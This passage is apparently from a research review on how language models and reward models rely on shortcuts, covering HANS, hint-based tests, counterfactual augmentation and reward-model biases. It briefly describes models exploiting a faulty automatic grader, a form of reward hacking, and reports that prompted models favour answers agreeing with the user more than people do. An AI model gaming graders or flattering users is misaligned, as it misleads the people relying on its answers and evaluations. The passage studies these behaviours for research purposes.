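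The labels of the three examples may explain this result. Yuan and colleagues chose the examples at random, and three random pairs from a balanced dataset have three different labels only 22% of the time. Song and colleagues note that models tend to favour a label that is common in the prompt, so repeating "entailment" there could have produced the result without any reliance on word overlap.

With three examples in its prompt, ChatGLM3-6B got 100% of the HANS entailments right and none of the non-entailments, which looks like complete reliance on word overlap. But it scored only 35.6% on ordinary MNLI pairs, about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. A HANS score is hard to interpret unless researchers also report how often the model gives each label on ordinary data.

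Asking for written reasoning greatly improved the 70B model's score on non-entailments when the prompt had examples, but hardly changed GPT-4's. Reasoning seems to have helped most where answers without it were least accurate, although Yuan and colleagues present it as a general way to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

### Hints and reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, so a shortcut can affect the steps as well as the answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines shortcut reasoning by comparing a model's answers to a question with and without a hint. If the answer is correct only with the hint, the reasoning that led to it counts as shortcut reasoning, however sensible it looks.

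This definition doesn't require knowing the training data or trusting the written reasoning. Its weakness is that models can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Suppose a model ignores the hint and gets each question right half the time, independently on each run. When the researcher removed the hint, half of the model's correct answers would become wrong and would count as shortcut reasoning. Researchers can correct for this by running each version several times, or by subtracting the number of cases where the answer is wrong with the hint and right without it.

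The paper uses a different comparison for models trained with a faulty automatic grader. It counts an answer as a shortcut if the answer passes the faulty grader and fails a sound one. This identifies answers that exploit the fault, but it doesn't show which feature of the question the model relied on, because the input never changes.

### Averaging over versions of the input

When the shortcut is known, its effect can be measured and partly removed by editing the text the model receives. Matton and colleagues do this with counterfactual test-time augmentation. A second language model or a simple rule rewrites the input once for each possible value of the shortcut, for example once with a man and once with a woman. The classifier labels every version, and the final prediction is a weighted average:

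prediction(x) = Σ w(s, x) × p(label | x rewritten with shortcut value s)

The weights *w* add up to 1. If they don't depend on the shortcut's value in the original text, and the rewrites change only the shortcut, then the final prediction doesn't depend on that value either.

To measure reliance with the same rewrites, the researcher subtracts the log-odds of the label in one version of each text from the log-odds in another, then averages the differences over all the texts. Matton and colleagues take the largest average difference between any two shortcut values as the strength of the shortcut. Using log-odds avoids the scale problem with UNMASK's probability shifts.

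The tests covered six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, two each from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. One task, described earlier, was sorting biographies into attorneys and paralegals. The other was judging whether a proposed solution to a maths problem was correct. In the maths task, the shortcut was a sentence at the end in which the user called the solution correct, called it incorrect, or was unsure.

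The table again shows how often a model correctly ranked two random examples with different labels, for instance by placing a correct solution above an incorrect one. In the "misleading" column, the user called 95% of the correct solutions incorrect, and 95% of the paralegals were men. The "helpful" column reverses these links.

| Task and models | Shortcut misleading | Shortcut helpful | Misleading, after averaging with equal weights |
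|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no fine-tuning | 11.3% | 94.8% | 60.9% |
| Maths, fine-tuned on the helpful link | 6.2% | 96.1% | 70.0% |
| Biographies, no fine-tuning | 76.2% | 81.4% | 79.2% |

The maths results in the top row come from untuned models, which had no training in this experiment on the link between opinion and correctness. Given how many solutions come with each opinion, a grader looking only at the opinion would score about 5% in the misleading column and 95% in the helpful one. These models come close to both scores, so they relied heavily on the opinion, but they relied much less on gender in the biographies.

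The models were also poor at grading maths. Even after averaging, which raised the untuned models' accuracy from 27.8% to 56.5%, they ranked only 60.9% of the pairs correctly. When the solution itself has so little effect on a model's ranking, a modest effect of the user's opinion can decide it. A stronger model's log-odds might shift just as much, and it could still rank most solutions correctly. Researchers who compare models should therefore report the shift in log-odds as well as the ranking.

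Deleting an opinion sentence works about as well as averaging. Deletion gave 61.9% for the untuned models, although their probabilities were less accurate. Averaging should be more useful for features that every text must have in some form, such as writing style.

### Why the right weights are hard to find

The best weight for each version is its shortcut value's share of the training examples with the same relevant content. Averaging the predictions with these weights gives the probability of the label based on the content alone. In general, one can't work out these shares from the classifier's predictions and unlabelled texts.

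A made-up example with two training sets shows the problem. Both have equal numbers of attorneys and paralegals.

| | Training set A | Training set B |
|---|---|---|
| Women among paralegals | 90% | 50% |
| Women among attorneys | 50% | 10% |
| Classifier's probability of "paralegal", female version | 75% | 75% |
| Classifier's probability of "paralegal", male version | 25% | 25% |
| Probability from the content alone | 62.5% | 37.5% |
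| Correct weight on the female version | 75% | 25% |

The classifier gives the same two predictions for sets A and B, but the right answer is "paralegal" for A and "attorney" for B. Equal weights would give 50%. The share of women among the unlabelled texts doesn't show which answer is right, because the method is meant for cases where the link between gender and occupation may have changed since training.

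Matton and colleagues propose weighting each version of a text by the probability the language model assigns to it. If the training data included many female paralegals, the model should assign a higher probability to the female version of a paralegal's biography. The weights are correct if the model's text probabilities match the training data and the rewrites differ only in the shortcut. These are strong assumptions, since clumsy rewriting also lowers a text's probability.

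Weighting by text probability ranked more pairs correctly than equal weights (93.0% against 91.3%) when the models were fine-tuned to predict both the biographies and their labels, but fewer (81.4% against 94.5%) when they were trained on the labels only. The researchers therefore use these weights only if the shortcut has a noticeable effect, the weights don't nearly all favour one value, and the weights change with the content in the expected direction. Otherwise they use equal weights, as they did for all the untuned models.

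If the formula for λ holds, averaging with fixed weights, such as equal weights, also keeps the texts in the right order. The probabilities may still be wrong, as in the example above.

### Rewrites by the model being tested

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) have a model write its own contrast examples. The model classifies a text, is told to edit it as little as possible so that its answer would change, and then classifies the edited version. They tested ten models on film reviews and SNLI pairs, with two labels in each task. The table shows how often the answer changed with the simplest prompt.

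| Model | Film reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.7% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Across all tasks and prompts, performance rose by an average of about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The gains were much smaller among the largest models. On film reviews, for example, Llama improved by only 2.5 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

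The researchers also tried keeping the original answer in the conversation and asking the model to list the words behind its answer before editing the text. They report that listing the words makes the edits look more convincing to people but lowers the rate of changed answers. With listing, the rate averaged 62.9%, which is lower than the 65.4% with the conversation kept but slightly higher than the 61.8% with the simplest prompt.

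A changed answer shows that a model can write a text it classifies differently, but not that it relied on a shortcut, because some edits, such as changing "dull" to "engaging", should change the answer. Testing for shortcuts would require picking out the edits that don't change the correct label. An example published with the prompts may be one of these. The model answers that "An animal is running outside" entails that a dog is chasing a ball across a field, then changes its answer when "animal" becomes "cat", although the correct answer is "no" both times.

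Kalyvas and colleagues compare the edits with passages that human annotators marked as evidence. For the largest models, between 50% and 59% of the changes fell inside those passages, compared with 26% to 34% for the smallest. Changes outside those passages could point to shortcuts, but they could also correct grammar or alter evidence that the annotators hadn't marked.

### Preference data

Language models also learn from preference data, in which each example has a request, two or more answers and a record of which answer is better. Developers use this data to train reward models, which score answers, and then train a language model to write answers that score highly. If a reward model favours long answers, the language model may learn to write long answers whether or not the extra length adds anything. In preference data, a minority example is one where the better answer lacks a feature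 that better answers usually have.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava searched for such features in RewardBench2, the benchmark whose safety section contains the apologetic refusals mentioned earlier. In the section on staying focused, nine of the top ten features involved length, formatting or other structure, and the main pattern was that rejected answers tended to be long or heavily formatted. A teacherly opening was linked to the label in the maths section, as were headings in the section on factual accuracy.

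No reward model was tested on this data, so the links show only what a model could learn from it. Some of the links also aren't shortcuts in the causal sense, because refusing a dangerous request usually does make the answer better. An apology is less essential, and a useful test would remove it while keeping the refusal.

Length is also a mixed case, because a longer answer may contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this extra information explains part of the link between length and reward. It cites evidence that scores rise when the added words are informative, and that the link flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

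### Reward models and rewritten answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. They used 100 requests for each feature and rewrote every answer twice, as in the RATE method, so that both versions came from a language model. Three people also compared each pair.

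The reward models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs. People liked the lists too, and disagreed with the models on only about 15% of pairs, so the models' preference may not show strong reliance on formatting. For jargon and vagueness, the models and the human majority disagreed more than half the time. Over all five features, they disagreed 39.4% of the time.

The researchers traced some of these preferences to the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the training label favoured it 54.4% of the time. They suggest that models turn small imbalances like this into much stronger preferences. The apparent increase may be partly due to their measure, the share of pairs in which the model favours the answer with jargon. A reward model that matched the data would give jargon a small bonus, about 0.18 in log-odds. When two answers differ only in jargon, even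 a tiny bonus determines which one scores higher, so the model could favour jargon every time without giving it too much weight. The average difference in score would be more informative.

The researchers ran the same comparisons on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompting each model to choose the better answer. The models chose the more agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. This is good evidence that the prompted models favor agreement more than people do, though most of the requests were opinions the researchers had generated for the test.

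Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, held correctness fixed more directly. They gave five reward models school maths problems with an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a longer version of the correct answer (477 words). A model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is the shorter or longer version.

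None of the five models did equally well with long and short correct answers. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured the long correct answers but was no better than chance with the shorter ones. Several newer models were more likely to choose an incorrect answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, which seems to have made the models prefer shorter answers instead.

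Bharadwaj and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned reward models on new pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but when the feature was agreement with the user, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had already favoured agreeable answers less often than people did, and the training made them favour such answers even less often.

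When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. The second result is easier to interpret, because a reader might reasonably prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged one, but has little reason to prefer a wrong answer that sounds certain.

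To reduce these effects, Fein and colleagues edited the reward model's internal representation of an answer. They averaged its vectors for long answers and for short ones, took the difference between the averages as a direction, and removed that direction:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

Here *h* is the vector for an answer and *p* is the direction, scaled to length 1. This narrowed the length gap without making the models less accurate on short answers, which suggests the direction accounted for much of the preference. It also worked for hedging and the order of answers, but it didn't work well for agreement with the user, which apparently has no single direction of this kind.

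All these tests start from features that the researchers chose. *RewardExplainer* instead has a language model suggest why a reward model scored one answer higher than another. A second step adds the suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the other, and the reward model scores both again. For three reward models, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's suggestions changed both scores in the expected direction. Training smaller models on the results of such tests raised this to between 38% and 48%. A suggestion could also pass because of other changes in the rewrites, so the test would be stronger with a control that adds and removes an unrelated behaviour.
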